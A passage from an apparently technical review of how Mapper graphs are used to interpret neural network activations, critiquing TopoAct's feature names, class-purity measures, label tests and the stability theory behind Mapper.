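The evidence for the names differs from case to case. In the bird and mammal case, the names follow the class labels closely. The branching node has 398 activation vectors, from classes such as oystercatcher and Brittany spaniel. Its averaged image looked to Rathore and colleagues like a bird's face in left profile combined with a dog-like face in right profile. One branch contains mainly bird species, such as bee eaters, robins and lorikeets, and its averaged images seem to show an eye and a beak. The other contains mostly dogs, wolves and foxes, and its images seem to show eyes and snouts. Counting the class labels in each branch would show how well "bird" and "mammal" fit, but the more specific claim that the vectors represent faces depends on the synthesized images.

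The class labels don't distinguish the wheel branch from the tread branch, because all the clusters contain vehicles, including minibuses, police vans, fire engines and limousines. The branching node has 136 vectors, and its averaged image looks like a dark round shape with a tread-like pattern. Rathore and colleagues saw dark swirls in one branch and tread-like textures in the other. They based the distinction entirely on how the synthesized images looked to them, and a real tyre has both properties.

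The first loop, in layer 4d, has six clusters whose most frequent classes are dogs and foxes. Going around the loop, Rathore and colleagues saw body fur in the first cluster, fur possibly from around the nose in the second, and ears in the third and fourth. The fifth had no clear subject and came from a wider range of animals, including Siamese cats and hogs. The sixth seemed to show eyes and noses. The researchers suggest from such cases that some loops capture different aspects of the same kind of object.

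At 30 per cent overlap, only neighbouring intervals share points, so triangles formed by three successive overlapping intervals cannot explain this loop. At least one slice must therefore contain two separate clusters from the loop. But the names do not explain why these clusters form a ring, because a dog's anatomy gives no reason to expect particular body parts to share activation vectors or the chain to close. The loop's name also omits the cluster that Rathore and colleagues could not identify.

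Rathore and colleagues found a second loop of six clusters in layer 5a and read it as the face, body and legs of birds. Three clusters seemed to show faces in left profile, with colours from red through blue to brown. The other three seemed to show bodies and legs with a feathery texture, though less clearly. One of these included photographs of leopards and jaguars as well as partridges and ruffed grouse. They attributed the big cats to texture, and "speckled" may be a better name for that cluster than any part of a bird.

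Their broadest reading is of layer 5b, where they picked out two nodes with many neighbours and found four shapes around each. The shapes around the first were square objects such as envelopes and bath towels, round ones such as bowls, pointed ones such as ties and hammers, and bottles. The second had the same four shapes but almost entirely different classes, including vests, dough, ladles and milk cans. They call these observations speculative and suggest the activations may have a self-similar structure.

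Almost all household objects would fit one of these four shapes, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of any structure in the layer. A fair comparison would apply the same four names to randomly picked nodes and count how often all four appear.

### From a node to a name

A user who clicks on a node in TopoAct sees the cluster's three most frequent classes, their shares of the cluster, and up to five photographs from each class. TopoAct also shows a synthesized image for each photograph's activation vector and an averaged image for the whole cluster next to these. For one node in layer 5a, the classes are fire engine, tow truck and electric locomotive. A user might call this node "large vehicle" or "front of a vehicle", and fifteen photographs may well fit both names.

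Fifteen photographs are about 4 per cent of the 381 vectors in the leg and face branching node. If 67 of those vectors came from images with neither legs nor faces, a random draw of fifteen would miss all 67 about one time in twenty. The photographs in TopoAct are less informative than a random draw, because they come only from the three most frequent classes. If those classes made up 15 per cent of a node, the user would never see an example from the other 85 per cent. Rathore and colleagues do not give the three classes' shares of the leg and face node.

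The whole photographs also don't show which position each vector came from. In a picture of a rugby match, the position could be on a leg, a face or a patch of grass. Outlining the receptive field on each photograph would have removed much of this uncertainty.

The synthesized images partly make up for it, because TopoAct computes them from the activation vectors. However, the user sees them next to the class names and photographs, and someone who has just looked at ten pictures of horses is more likely to see a leg in a blurred brown shape. Agreement between the two kinds of image is therefore weaker support for a name than it would be if one person had named the photographs and another, who had not seen the photographs, had named the synthesized images.

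Rathore and colleagues also chose which cases to report and named them knowing which nodes belonged to which branch. They note in their supplement that the examples contain relatively small clusters, for which averaged images are more meaningful. Names for larger clusters may therefore be less reliable.

Such reports are useful for proposing hypotheses. "Leg" and "face" are specific enough to test, and few people would have thought to compare those two features in layer 4c without the graph. But the reports are not enough to estimate how often such readings are right, which would require selecting branches by a rule fixed in advance and testing each name separately. Rathore and colleagues describe five branches and loops from a set of 54 graphs and do not say how many others they examined and could not name.

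According to Ballester and colleagues, Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson applied Mapper to the filter weights of VGG16 in 2019 and found that a circle was the dominant shape in every convolutional layer except the first and the thirteenth. A 2008 study had already found a circle in small patches of natural photographs, so the two researchers had a known shape to compare their graphs with. Rathore and colleagues had no such standard for "leg" or "tread".

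### Class branches in ResNet-18

Rathore and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and it classified 93.24 per cent of images correctly. In one graph of the last layer they studied, a node containing both horses and deer split into two branches, one with deer and the other with horses. In another graph of the same layer, a node with frogs and cats led to one branch with only cats and another with only frogs.

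These names are better supported than "leg" or "tread", because each one is a class that the network learned to predict. They are also less informative about the network, because a classifier with 93 per cent accuracy must separate most horses from most deer somewhere, and one would expect it to do so in the last layer.

Rathore and colleagues also suggest that the graphs show the layer at which the network first begins to tell horses from deer, since no earlier layer's graph forked so clearly into branches for the two classes. That doesn't follow, because a Mapper graph with the norm as its lens can fail to show a difference that is present in the activations, as the path-shaped graph of the nine-point Y did. To find that layer, one could train a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and see where it starts to succeed.

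The branching node may mix frogs and cats because its activation vectors are short, though Rathore and colleagues attribute the mixing to the animals' similar postures. Comparing postures inside and outside the node would help to decide between these explanations, but they do not report such a comparison.

In *Mapper Interactive*, a paper on a general tool for building these graphs, Zhou, Chalapathi and colleagues (2020) applied Mapper to the same layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With 40 intervals and 20 per cent overlap, as in the horse and deer case, they found that the images of each class formed a separate branch. A plot of the first two principal components did not separate the classes well.

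This result makes the individual forks less surprising. Ten classes form 45 possible pairs, and if every class has its own branch, some pairs must divide at a shared node. The fork between horses and deer seems meaningful because the animals look alike, while explaining the one between frogs and cats requires an appeal to posture. A more informative test would rank all 45 pairs by visual similarity beforehand and then check whether the most similar pairs share branching nodes more often.

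The class branches do at least recur under another sampling method. Purvine and colleagues later found similar branches in a late layer of ResNet-18, both when they used one random activation vector per image and when they used the vectors from all positions.

Rathore and colleagues present the ResNet-18 branches as a sign that their findings are not specific to one network or dataset, and Ballester and colleagues repeat this claim in their survey. The evidence supports the claim for branching in general, but not for names such as "leg", because none of the reported ResNet-18 branches corresponds to a part of an object.

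The leg and face reading is worded more firmly in the survey than in the original paper. Rathore and colleagues wrote that one branch "appears to capture" the leg of an animal. According to the survey, the activation images "showed" that the nodes were associated with animal legs, but the survey cites no new test of that label.

### Case studies since 2024

Few researchers have added Mapper readings of vision models in recent years. *HOLE* (2025), a paper on another topological method, describes Mapper tools as dominant in topological visualization of neural networks, but it names only two, TopoAct and TopoBERT, and TopoBERT is for language models. Several recent studies of vision transformers group activations with methods other than Mapper. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch, using information from the other patches.

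*TopoMap++* (2024) used a topological method that produces a flat layout. The researchers used an object detector to crop objects from street photographs, and passed only the crops through a vision transformer. A person who inspects a cluster therefore sees the same part of the photograph that the network received, which avoids TopoAct's problem with whole images. The researchers identified groups of cars in a particular profile, and described one group as cars stopped at a traffic light. However, a single crop cannot show whether a car is moving. Cars that stop in the same place also share an angle and a background, either of which could have produced the group.

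*Cluster Paths* (2025) collected one vector for each of 150,000 ImageNet images at each stage of a vision transformer. It grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides points into a preset number of groups that do not overlap and so produces no branches. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, then named the groups. Its names at the fourth stage included "Clear-sky backdrop", "Cloudy backgrounds", "Natural perches" and "Manmade perches". All four describe an animal's surroundings, which a person looking for names of animals might have overlooked.

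*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a browser that uses UMAP to map 32,000 concepts extracted from the vision transformer DINOv2. Clicking on a concept shows how strongly it responds in each patch of a 16 by 16 grid and in five additional vectors that belong to no patch. Using this display, the researchers noticed that some concepts respond only in a few of the additional vectors, and they suggest that these concepts capture properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. A TopoAct user could not have noticed this, because TopoAct's photographs do not show where the response occurred.

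The most recent Mapper case concerns CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. In *TopoAlign*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset and paired each with the best matching of its five captions. They built one Mapper graph from the image vectors and another from the caption vectors, both with 50 intervals, 50 per cent overlap and minPts of 3. As the lens, they used the cosine distance between an image and its caption, which is small when their vectors point in similar directions.

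With this lens, two nearly identical photographs can fall into different slices if one has a better caption. A split in the image graph may therefore come from the captions, even though the clustering uses only the image vectors.

Yan and colleagues linked nodes in the two graphs that contained the same image and caption pairs, and an algorithm then found 24 matching regions. In one region, the image graph grouped women together, with or without a fire hydrant, and kept hydrants without women separate. The caption graph grouped hydrants together, with or without a woman, and kept women without hydrants separate. Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP emphasizes different aspects of the same scenes in images and in captions.

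This reading has better support than most of those from TopoAct because it relies on objects that people had already labelled in the COCO photographs, rather than on somebody's interpretation of synthesized pictures. But Yan and colleagues selected the region as an example, and they do not report whether the same grouping appears with another lens or another value of ε.

They also used the language model GPT-4o to summarize the captions in each group. One set of images included tennis players, indoor rooms, trains and dining tables. GPT-4o summarized their captions as "urban or outdoor settings with people engaging in various activities", which does not fit the rooms or the dining tables. Yan and colleagues took the group as evidence that captions describe varied scenes in coarse terms, but some of the coarseness may come from the summary.

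Five researchers tried the tool, four of them with the CLIP graphs. Each had a 15-minute tutorial and then explored the graphs for half an hour. They commented on the tool's design, and the sessions did not test whether the names were correct. One of the four at first assumed that nodes close together on the screen represented similar clusters.

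## Tests against class labels

Mapper builds its graph without using the class labels of the photographs in a classification dataset, so an analyst can check the clusters by colouring the finished graph by class and counting the classes in each node. This check doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a synthesized image. However, it can confirm a cluster's name only if that name is a class label, and the published counting methods can make a node look purer or more mixed than it is.

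### Class branches by layer and sample

Purvine and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They collected activation vectors from the 50,000 training images, labeled each vector with the class of its image and drew each Mapper node as a pie chart of its vectors' labels.

Purvine and colleagues used the L2 norm as the lens and tuned three settings by hand, choosing 40 intervals, 25 per cent overlap and a minPts of 5. They then chose ε for each layer and sample with the elbow method, using the distance from each point to its fifth-nearest neighbour. They do not say what they looked for while tuning. If they preferred graphs that separated the classes well, the labels influenced the construction indirectly, and the match between branches and labels is weaker evidence that the branches exist.

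With both random vectors and vectors from all positions, single-label branches are clear at layer 16, the last convolutional layer, and gradually fade in earlier layers. The foreground sample already has notable class branches at layer 15. Purvine and colleagues count this earlier branching among their findings, but Ballester and colleagues write that it is not evident from the experiments; both groups judged by looking at the graphs.

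The values of ε add to the doubt, because they differ greatly between the samples at layer 15:

| Sample | ε at layer 15 | ε at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one vector per image | 4.22 | 8.71 |
| All positions | 2.50 | 8.52 |
| Foreground, one vector per image | 8.50 | 10.65 |
| Background, one vector per image | 8.19 | 12.09 |

A larger cloud is usually denser, which may explain the low ε for all positions. But the random and foreground samples both have 50,000 vectors, and ε is still twice as large for the foreground. The elbow method may correctly give a larger ε because the foreground sample is more spread out. Even so, the comparison changes both the sample and ε, and only graphs of each sample over a range of ε would show whether the earlier branches come from the foreground.

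The background sample also separated the classes at layers 15 and 16. Purvine and colleagues infer that background pixels probably play an important role in separating the classes. This is plausible, since sky often surrounds airplanes and water often surrounds ships. If so, a node containing only vectors labeled "airplane" could consist of vectors from the sky, because every vector inherits the label of its whole image.

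Another possible explanation is that the object itself contributes to the branches. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and receptive fields late in the network are large, so even the receptive field with the most background may include much of the airplane. Erasing the object from each image and collecting the background vectors again would help separate the two explanations. If the branches remained, the background alone would be enough to produce them.

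### Noise, other networks and other training runs

To test stability, Purvine and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every pixel of all 50,000 images and rebuilt the graphs for the last convolutional layer. The graphs looked stable at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the classes separated less well as the noise increased. At 0.3, the branches were still good with five foreground vectors sampled per image, but less clear with one foreground vector or with all positions.

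They kept ε at the values used for the clean images. This makes the graphs easier to compare, but noise can also change the distances between activation vectors, so some branches may have disappeared because the old ε no longer suited the data. The test changed only the images, so it does not show whether the branches would remain with a different number of intervals or a different overlap.

Purvine and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 13,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,300 from each of ten classes. They used pretrained versions of ResNet-18, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and AlexNet, which have between 6.6 million and 61.1 million parameters. The graphs of each network's last layer had similar class branches for both random and foreground vectors, so class branches are not limited to one network or to small images. However, the repeat did not cover earlier layers, so it did not test the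 leg, face, wheel and tread readings of InceptionV1, which come from a middle layer.

All the CIFAR-10 graphs come from a single trained network. Purvine and colleagues argue that the underlying structure would recur in other training runs. Their evidence comes from persistent homology, a method that records the distances at which connected pieces and loops appear and disappear in a point cloud. They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks from different random starting weights and measured how much these records differed between layers. A layer's differences from the other layers of its own network correlated at about 0.91 with its differences from the layers of another network.

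This is indirect evidence about branches. The records contain no labels, and two networks could have similar differences between layers but different branches. The measure also failed a sensitivity test, in which it should have detected the removal of important directions of variation from a layer's vectors. It may therefore also miss real differences between training runs. Building Mapper graphs for several of the 100 networks would have been a more direct check.

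### Three measures of purity

Purvine and colleagues defined three measures of how well a graph separates the classes. The node-wise purity of node i is

α_i = 1 / c_i,

where c_i is the number of different class labels in the node. A node with only cats scores 1, and a node with cats and dogs scores 1/2. The point-wise purity of an activation vector x is the average over the n_x nodes that contain it:

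β_x = (1 / n_x) Σ α_i.

The class-wise purity of class k is the average of β_x over the N_k vectors of that class:

γ_k = (1 / N_k) Σ β_x.

Suppose that in the nine-point Y from earlier, a, c, d, e and f are cats and b, g, h and i are frogs, so each arm contains one class and the stem contains both. The nodes {a, b, c} and {c, d, e, g, h} each score 1/2, and the arm nodes {e, f} and {h, i} each score 1. Point e lies in one node that scores 1/2 and one that scores 1, so its point-wise purity is 3/4. The five cats have point-wise purities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, which gives a class-wise purity of 0.65. The frogs' class-wise purity is about 0.69.

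In the ResNet-18 graphs, node-wise purity was higher in deeper layers. The type of sample made little difference, although five foreground vectors per image gave slightly higher values and random vectors gave lower ones. Class-wise purity also generally rose with depth, but it stayed below 0.6 for all ten classes in every layer where Purvine and colleagues plotted it.

A value just below 0.6 can describe different graphs. If half the vectors of a class lie only in pure nodes and the other half only in nodes with all ten classes, the class-wise purity is 0.55. If every vector of the class lies in a node with one other class, the purity is 0.5. The first graph has a clean branch and a mixed centre, while the second may have no clean branch.

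### Stray points and small nodes

Node-wise purity depends on the number of classes in a node, regardless of how many points each class has. A node with 999 cats and one dog scores 1/2, the same as a node with 500 of each. A single mislabelled photograph can halve the score of a large, otherwise uniform node, so low purity is weak evidence that a node is substantially mixed.

The score also depends on node size. The following calculation does not come from Purvine and colleagues. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and each point in a node receives its label at random. A node with m points then contains on average

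10 × (1 − 0.9^m)

different classes, because each class has a probability of 0.9^m of not appearing.

| Points in the node | Average number of classes | Average node-wise purity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 0.10 |

With random labels, a node of five points therefore looks two and a half times as pure as a node of fifty. This could account for part of the rise in purity with depth, since node-wise purity would rise even with random labels if an early layer had one large cluster per slice and a late layer had many small ones. Purvine and colleagues do not report purity for shuffled labels, so the size of this effect in their graphs is unknown.

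However, chance does not explain the single-label branches at layer 16. Five random labels all match only once in 10,000 draws, and a branch contains several single-label nodes. Node size also does not explain why five foreground vectors per image gave higher purity than one random vector. The foreground sample has five times as many points, so its nodes would tend to be larger and therefore less pure.

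A better score would use the share of each class and have the same chance level for every node size. One candidate is the probability that two different points drawn from the node have the same label:

s = Σ m_k(m_k − 1) / (m(m − 1)),

where m_k is the number of points with label k. The node with 999 cats and one dog scores 0.998, and the even split scores 0.50. With random labels from ten equal classes, the expected score is 0.1 whether the node has five points or fifty. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.9 then gives a score that is 0 on average for random labels and 1 for a pure node. If the classes differ in size, an analyst can estimate the chance level by shuffling the labels many times and recalculating the score on the same graph.

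Labels have to be shuffled by image, so that all vectors from the same image still share a label. When a sample includes all positions, vectors from neighbouring positions always share a label and are probably similar, because their receptive fields overlap. Fifty vectors in a pure "horse" node could come from only four photographs. Shuffling the labels of individual vectors would ignore this and make the chance level too low. Samples with one vector per image do not have this problem, and the class branches appear in those too.

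The formula for point-wise purity gives no value for a vector that belongs to no node, so a corrected score also needs a stated rule for the vectors that DBSCAN labels as noise. If these vectors tend to lie between classes, leaving them out makes the graph look purer than the data. Reporting the proportion of vectors left out of each class would show how serious the problem is.

### Purity under adversarial training

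*Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a different purity measure to compare networks. An adversarial attack changes an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In adversarial training, the network learns from such altered inputs.

According to Ballester and colleagues, the purity of node i in this work is

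1 − H(D_i) / H(D),

where D_i is the distribution of labels in the node, D is an even distribution over all classes and H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. A node with one class scores 1, and a node with all classes in equal numbers scores 0. With ten classes, 999 cats and one dog score 0.997, while 500 of each score 0.70, so a stray point has little effect.

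This measure is even more sensitive to node size, though. A node of five points cannot contain ten classes, so its lowest possible score is 0.30. With random labels, a node of five scores about 0.41 on average, compared with about 0.04 for a node of fifty. Zhou and colleagues averaged purity over the graph, weighting each node by its number of activation vectors. This reduces the influence of small nodes but does not remove the bias in their scores.

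The tests used two networks: a simple fully connected network trained on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The graphs for both were built from the training data at one of the deepest layers. In the MNIST network, nodes without a dominant label captured the boundaries between classes, and stronger attacks produced more nodes with low accuracy. In the ResNet-18, stronger attacks coincided with lower average purity and lower accuracy on test images.

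Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks make the inputs harder to distinguish in the activations, which lowers accuracy. The results fit that explanation, but the attack could reduce purity and accuracy separately. To show that the loss of distinction causes the errors, one would have to change the activations while keeping the attack the same.

Rathore and colleagues suggested that forks in the graphs could guide corrections during training. If two classes separate at some layer but the network still confuses them, an expert might add training data for those classes. Zhou and colleagues used the graphs to refine networks by training them further on misclassified examples from nodes with low accuracy. This improved the MNIST network slightly and had no effect on the ResNet-18. The extra training may have been the wrong remedy, so the nodes may still describe the boundaries correctly,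 but the experiment gives little support to the idea that a purity graph shows how to repair a network.

### True labels and predicted labels

Recent label tests of Mapper graphs have mainly used language models. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) asked whether the graph follows the true labels or the model's predictions, a question that also matters for images. They trained the language model RoBERTa-Large to recognize offensive posts in a set of 10,753 tweets. The true label for each tweet was the majority vote of five people.

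For each test tweet, Rair and colleagues recorded the last-layer vector that the classifier takes as input. They built graphs for six lenses, including the L2 norm and two random directions, using 40 intervals with 30 per cent overlap. They clustered the points with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts to differences in density. They then counted the connected components (the separate pieces of the graph) in which at least 90 per cent of the points had the same label.

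| Annotators who agreed | Accuracy of the model | Components pure in true labels | Components pure in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 61.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 82.2% | 54.8% | 98.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 95.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% |

The components match the model's predictions much more closely than they match the true labels, and the gap is widest where people disagreed most. Small components could inflate both figures, because the minimum cluster size was two and there were only two labels. But both columns use the same components, so small size alone cannot explain the gap unless the predictions were much more one-sided than the true labels.

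The result is less surprising because the classifier computes its predictions from these vectors, so vectors that lie close together will usually receive the same prediction. Rair and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the model makes predictions at the level of whole regions, but a model that classifies each tweet separately could produce the same graph if similar vectors lead to similar scores.

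They report the same pattern in other models, but BERT-Base, a smaller language model, is a partial exception. For the most disputed tweets, only 59.2 per cent of its components were pure in predictions. For tweets on which all five people agreed, the figures for predictions and true labels were almost identical, at 68.6 and 68.1 per cent. Mapper graphs of trained classifiers therefore do not always show the near-perfect purity found in RoBERTa-Large.

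The choice of lens also affected purity. For tweets on which four people agreed, the proportion of components pure in true labels ranged from 33.3 to 79.2 per cent across the six lenses, even though the vectors were the same. One of the random directions gave the highest figure, and the L2 norm gave 50.0 per cent, so a high score does not show that the analyst chose a meaningful lens. An analyst who tries several lenses and reports the purest graph will overstate the separation.

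With a lens that runs from the centre of one class to the centre of the other, HDBSCAN discarded 20.0 to 27.4 per cent of the tweets after training, leaving them out of the graphs. Rair and colleagues think ambiguous tweets near the boundary were more likely to be discarded. With the L2 norm as the lens, it discarded 5.6 to 9.4 per cent.

Rair and colleagues also built graphs from the model before training it on offensive tweets. Component purity was lower then, and neighbouring nodes were less likely to have the same majority label. The increase after training was smallest for the most disputed tweets. Yan and colleagues compared graphs from different points in one training run of a BERT model that learned to sort 4,872 words, mostly prepositions, into 57 types of meaning. The graph had more components with mixed labels after two passes through the training data than after six.

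Such comparisons link class separation to training, which a single graph of a trained network cannot do. The equivalent for the CIFAR-10 graphs would be to analyse a ResNet-18 with random weights, using the same rule for choosing ε.

The CIFAR-10 graphs also cannot show whether branches follow labels or predictions, because the network was trained on the same images and probably classified most of them correctly. Test images that it misclassifies would be more informative. If a horse that the network classifies as a deer lies in the deer branch, the branch follows the prediction, and a more accurate name for it is "images that the network classifies as deer".

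### Names that are not classes

A network that has learned its task would be expected to produce pure branches at layer 16, as well as the fork between horses and deer. The branches support readings such as "horse", "deer", "frog" and "cat", and they show that Mapper can display a separation when one exists.

Tests against class labels do not show what the images in a branch have in common apart from their label. If a network memorized randomly assigned labels, its last layers would have to separate those arbitrary groups, and a Mapper graph of the training images might have pure branches whose images share no visual property. Repeating the test on new images would rule this out, because a network cannot classify new images correctly from memorized labels.

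A class can also contain several groups. Using *ChannelExplorer*, a tool that compares activations by class without Mapper, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) found overlapping clusters for different kinds of shark but several separate clusters within the dog class. Each dog cluster would have perfect class purity, but the label cannot be used to tell whether the clusters differ in breed, posture or background.

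A node can have low class purity even when a body-part name describes it correctly. Suppose a node contains only vectors from legs, with equal numbers from horses, deer, dogs and cats. The name "leg" fits every member, but the node-wise purity is 1/4. A node of horse heads, horse legs and pasture would have a purity of 1 if all the photographs were labeled "horse". The fading of class branches in earlier layers is therefore not evidence for or against readings such as "leg" and "face", which might describe those layers well.

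The same applies to the wheel and tread branches, which both contain vehicles. Testing either name requires labels for parts and textures at each vector's position.

Class labels are a more promising test for the bird and mammal branches in layer 5a of InceptionV1. ImageNet labels give the species or breed, and anyone can group them into birds and mammals before looking at the graph. The network was trained to separate 1,000 individual classes, without labels for these two larger groups. If nearly all the vectors in one branch came from birds and nearly all those in the other from mammals, well above the level for shuffled labels, we would learn more about the network than from a pure "horse" branch in its last layer.

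## Mathematical results and resampling tests of stability

A branch can contain only birds and still appear at just one value of ε or in just one sample of images, so class labels do not directly test the existence claim. Mapper provably finds the real branches and loops of a shape under certain conditions, but Rathore and colleagues could not confirm that activation vectors meet those conditions. Their check on the leg and face branches is also weaker evidence than it appears to be.

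### The Reeb graph as a target

The theorems compare the Mapper graph with the Reeb graph, which shrinks each connected piece of a continuous shape at each lens value to a single point.

*Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper* (Carrière and Oudot, 2015) shows that a Mapper graph keeps some of the Reeb graph's branches and holes and loses others. Which ones it keeps depends on where the intervals lie relative to the lens values at which the shape splits or joins. As the intervals get shorter, the Mapper graph converges to the Reeb graph.

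*Statistical Analysis and Parameter Selection for Mapper* (Carrière, Michel and Oudot, 2017) extended the comparison to finite samples. It describes a graph by listing its trunks, branches and holes, with the lens values at which each begins and ends. For a balloon shaped like a pair of trousers, 100 cm high with legs that join at 75 cm, and with height as the lens, the list has a trunk from 0 to 100 and a branch from 0 to 75, because one leg counts as part of the trunk.

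The bottleneck distance measures how far apart two such lists are. It pairs features of the same type, and the mismatch of each pair is the larger of the difference between their beginnings and the difference between their ends. A feature left unpaired has a mismatch of half its length. The distance is the largest single mismatch under the pairing that makes this largest mismatch as small as possible.

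If r is the length of the intervals, g the overlap as a fraction of that length and δ the neighbour distance in the clustering step, Carrière and colleagues proved that

distance(Reeb graph, Mapper graph) ≤ r + 2ω(δ),

where ω(δ) limits how much the lens can change between two points that are δ apart. The shape must be smooth and compact, and three further conditions apply:

- δ is at most a quarter of the shape's reach and of its convexity radius. The reach is small if the shape bends sharply or if separate parts come close together, and the convexity radius sets a similar limit for distances measured along the shape.
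- Any two sample points within δ of each other have lens values that differ by less than gr, the width of the overlap.
- No point of the shape is more than δ/4 from the nearest sample point.

The limit on lens values prevents missing edges. If two neighbouring points lay on opposite sides of an overlap with no sample point inside it, their clusters would share no point and the graph would have no edge between them.

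For the balloon, r is 10 cm, g is 40 per cent and δ is 1 cm. Height changes by at most 1 cm over a distance of 1 cm, so the bound is 12 cm. An unpaired branch counts as half its length, so any branch in the Mapper graph longer than 24 cm must correspond to a branch of the balloon. The 75 cm leg is well above this threshold, but a 15 cm fork could be an artifact.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for activation vectors, although Carrière and colleagues did not calculate it. The lengths of two vectors that are δ apart differ by at most δ, so with the L2 norm as the lens, a branch must be longer than 2r + 4δ for the theorem to certify it. At 20 per cent overlap, each further node adds 0.8r to a branch. The deer branch in ResNet-18 has two labelled nodes beyond the branching node. If these are the whole branch, its length is 1.6r, which is too short however small δ is. The branch may still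 be real, because the bound covers the worst case.

The theorem's assumptions also differ from TopoAct's method. The theorem covers clusters formed by joining all points within δ of each other, which corresponds to DBSCAN with a minPts of 1, while TopoAct uses 5. It requires an overlap below 50 per cent, which excludes two of TopoAct's six settings.

Even where the theorem applies, it supports only part of a reading. The list of features does not record how the features connect, so different graphs can have the same list. It also does not record which activation vectors belong to a branch, and a reading such as "leg" depends on that. Finally, the target is the Reeb graph for the chosen lens, and Sen and colleagues note that Mapper may suppress or fragment features that do not align with the lens.

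### The sampling assumption

To turn the theorem into a rule for choosing settings, Carrière and colleagues assume that the sampling distribution is (a, b)-standard. For every point x of the shape and every radius t, the probability that a sampled point falls within t of x must satisfy

P(B(x, t)) ≥ min(1, a·t^b).

In other words, no part of the shape may be too unlikely to appear in the sample. The number b is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. If a and b are known, the rule for n points is

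δ = 8 (2 log n / (an))^(1/b),

with an overlap between one third and one half. The interval length should be just above V/g, where V is the largest difference in lens value between two sample points within δ of each other. Carrière and colleagues proved that in the worst case no other method of estimating the Reeb graph can do much better.

Because of the exponent 1/b, reducing δ takes many more points when the data are high-dimensional. Ignoring the logarithm, halving δ takes 2^b times as many points, which is four times as many if b is 2 and about a million times as many if b is 20.

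A second version of the rule still requires the distribution to be (a, b)-standard but does not require the analyst to know a and b. The analyst draws a subset of the data and sets δ to the largest distance from any data point to its nearest point in the subset. For TopoAct's 300,000 vectors, the subset would have about 23,700. A single isolated vector could then make δ so large that separate groups merge. Carrière and colleagues acknowledge that Mapper is not robust to outliers, and they filtered the noise out of one of their datasets before building its graph.

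Rathore and colleagues considered this framework but decided that its assumptions did not apply in their setting. They were willing to assume that the activations form a compact set, but they could not verify that their sample came from an (a, b)-standard distribution or that 300,000 vectors were enough to approximate the underlying space.

This is a sound reason not to claim the theorem's guarantee, though it does not show that the assumption is false. The assumption seems most doubtful for very strong responses, because vector lengths in InceptionV1 have long-tailed distributions and few vectors are that long. In the ResNet-18 graphs of Purvine and colleagues, the class branches also lay towards the stronger responses. If the same is true of InceptionV1, the theorem is least likely to apply where researchers found their branches.

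Brown, Bobrowski and colleagues (2019) make weaker assumptions in *Probabilistic Convergence and Stability of Random Mapper Graphs*. The shape need not be smooth, as long as its structure changes at only finitely many lens values. The data may also be noisy if their distribution is concentrated closely enough around the shape for the chosen cover. As the number of points grows, the probability tends to 1 that the distance between the Reeb graph and a variant of Mapper called the enhanced mapper graph is at most the resolution of the cover.

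This result concerns the limit as samples grow, so an analyst cannot use it to judge whether 300,000 vectors are enough. Also, TopoAct draws ordinary Mapper graphs rather than enhanced ones. Bei Wang co-wrote both papers, and Rathore and colleagues write that the gap between theory and practice is still large.

### Resampling the data

Carrière and colleagues also used the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample. They drew a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, rebuilt the Mapper graph and measured its bottleneck distance from the original graph. They repeated this 100 times and set η to the distance that only 15 per cent of the rebuilt graphs exceeded. A feature longer than 2η passes at the 85 per cent level.

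| Data | Number of points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes study | 145 patients | Both flares pass |
| Photographs of a toy duck from different angles | 72 images | A loop appears in the graph but does not pass |
| Surface of an ant model | 4,706 | Small, nearly horizontal branches do not pass |

The diabetes result adds to earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who found the same two flares with settings they chose by hand. The duck result shows that a real feature can fail a stability test. There is good reason to expect a loop in the photographs, because the camera angle gives them a circular order. Carrière and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of images.

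They have not proved that the bootstrap is valid for Mapper graphs. Their theorem does give confidence regions, but these are often too wide to use. For a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side, the regions were still very large with 10 million points.

Bootstrapping TopoAct's graphs by drawing vectors with replacement would leave out about 37 per cent of the vectors and duplicate others. DBSCAN would count each duplicate as a separate neighbour, so vectors in sparse regions could become core points. Choosing a different random position in each image would avoid this. Layer 4c has 144 positions per image away from the edges, so the same 300,000 images could supply many new point clouds. If the leg and face branches appeared in most of the resulting graphs, they would not be an accident of the positions drawn. A new set of images would test whether the branches also depend on the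 choice of images.

Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to the chosen images and activation vectors, and that further analysis is needed to show how stable the examples are. The noise experiment by Purvine and colleagues provides only part of that analysis, because it changed the pixels of the same images and covered only class branches in the last convolutional layer.

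### Measuring instability directly

*A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues, 2019) measures how much the clusters change between samples. It starts from a distance between ordinary clusterings, which is the fraction of points that receive different labels once the clusters have been matched as well as possible. Suppose one run divides six points into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Only point 3 changes cluster, so the distance is 1/6.

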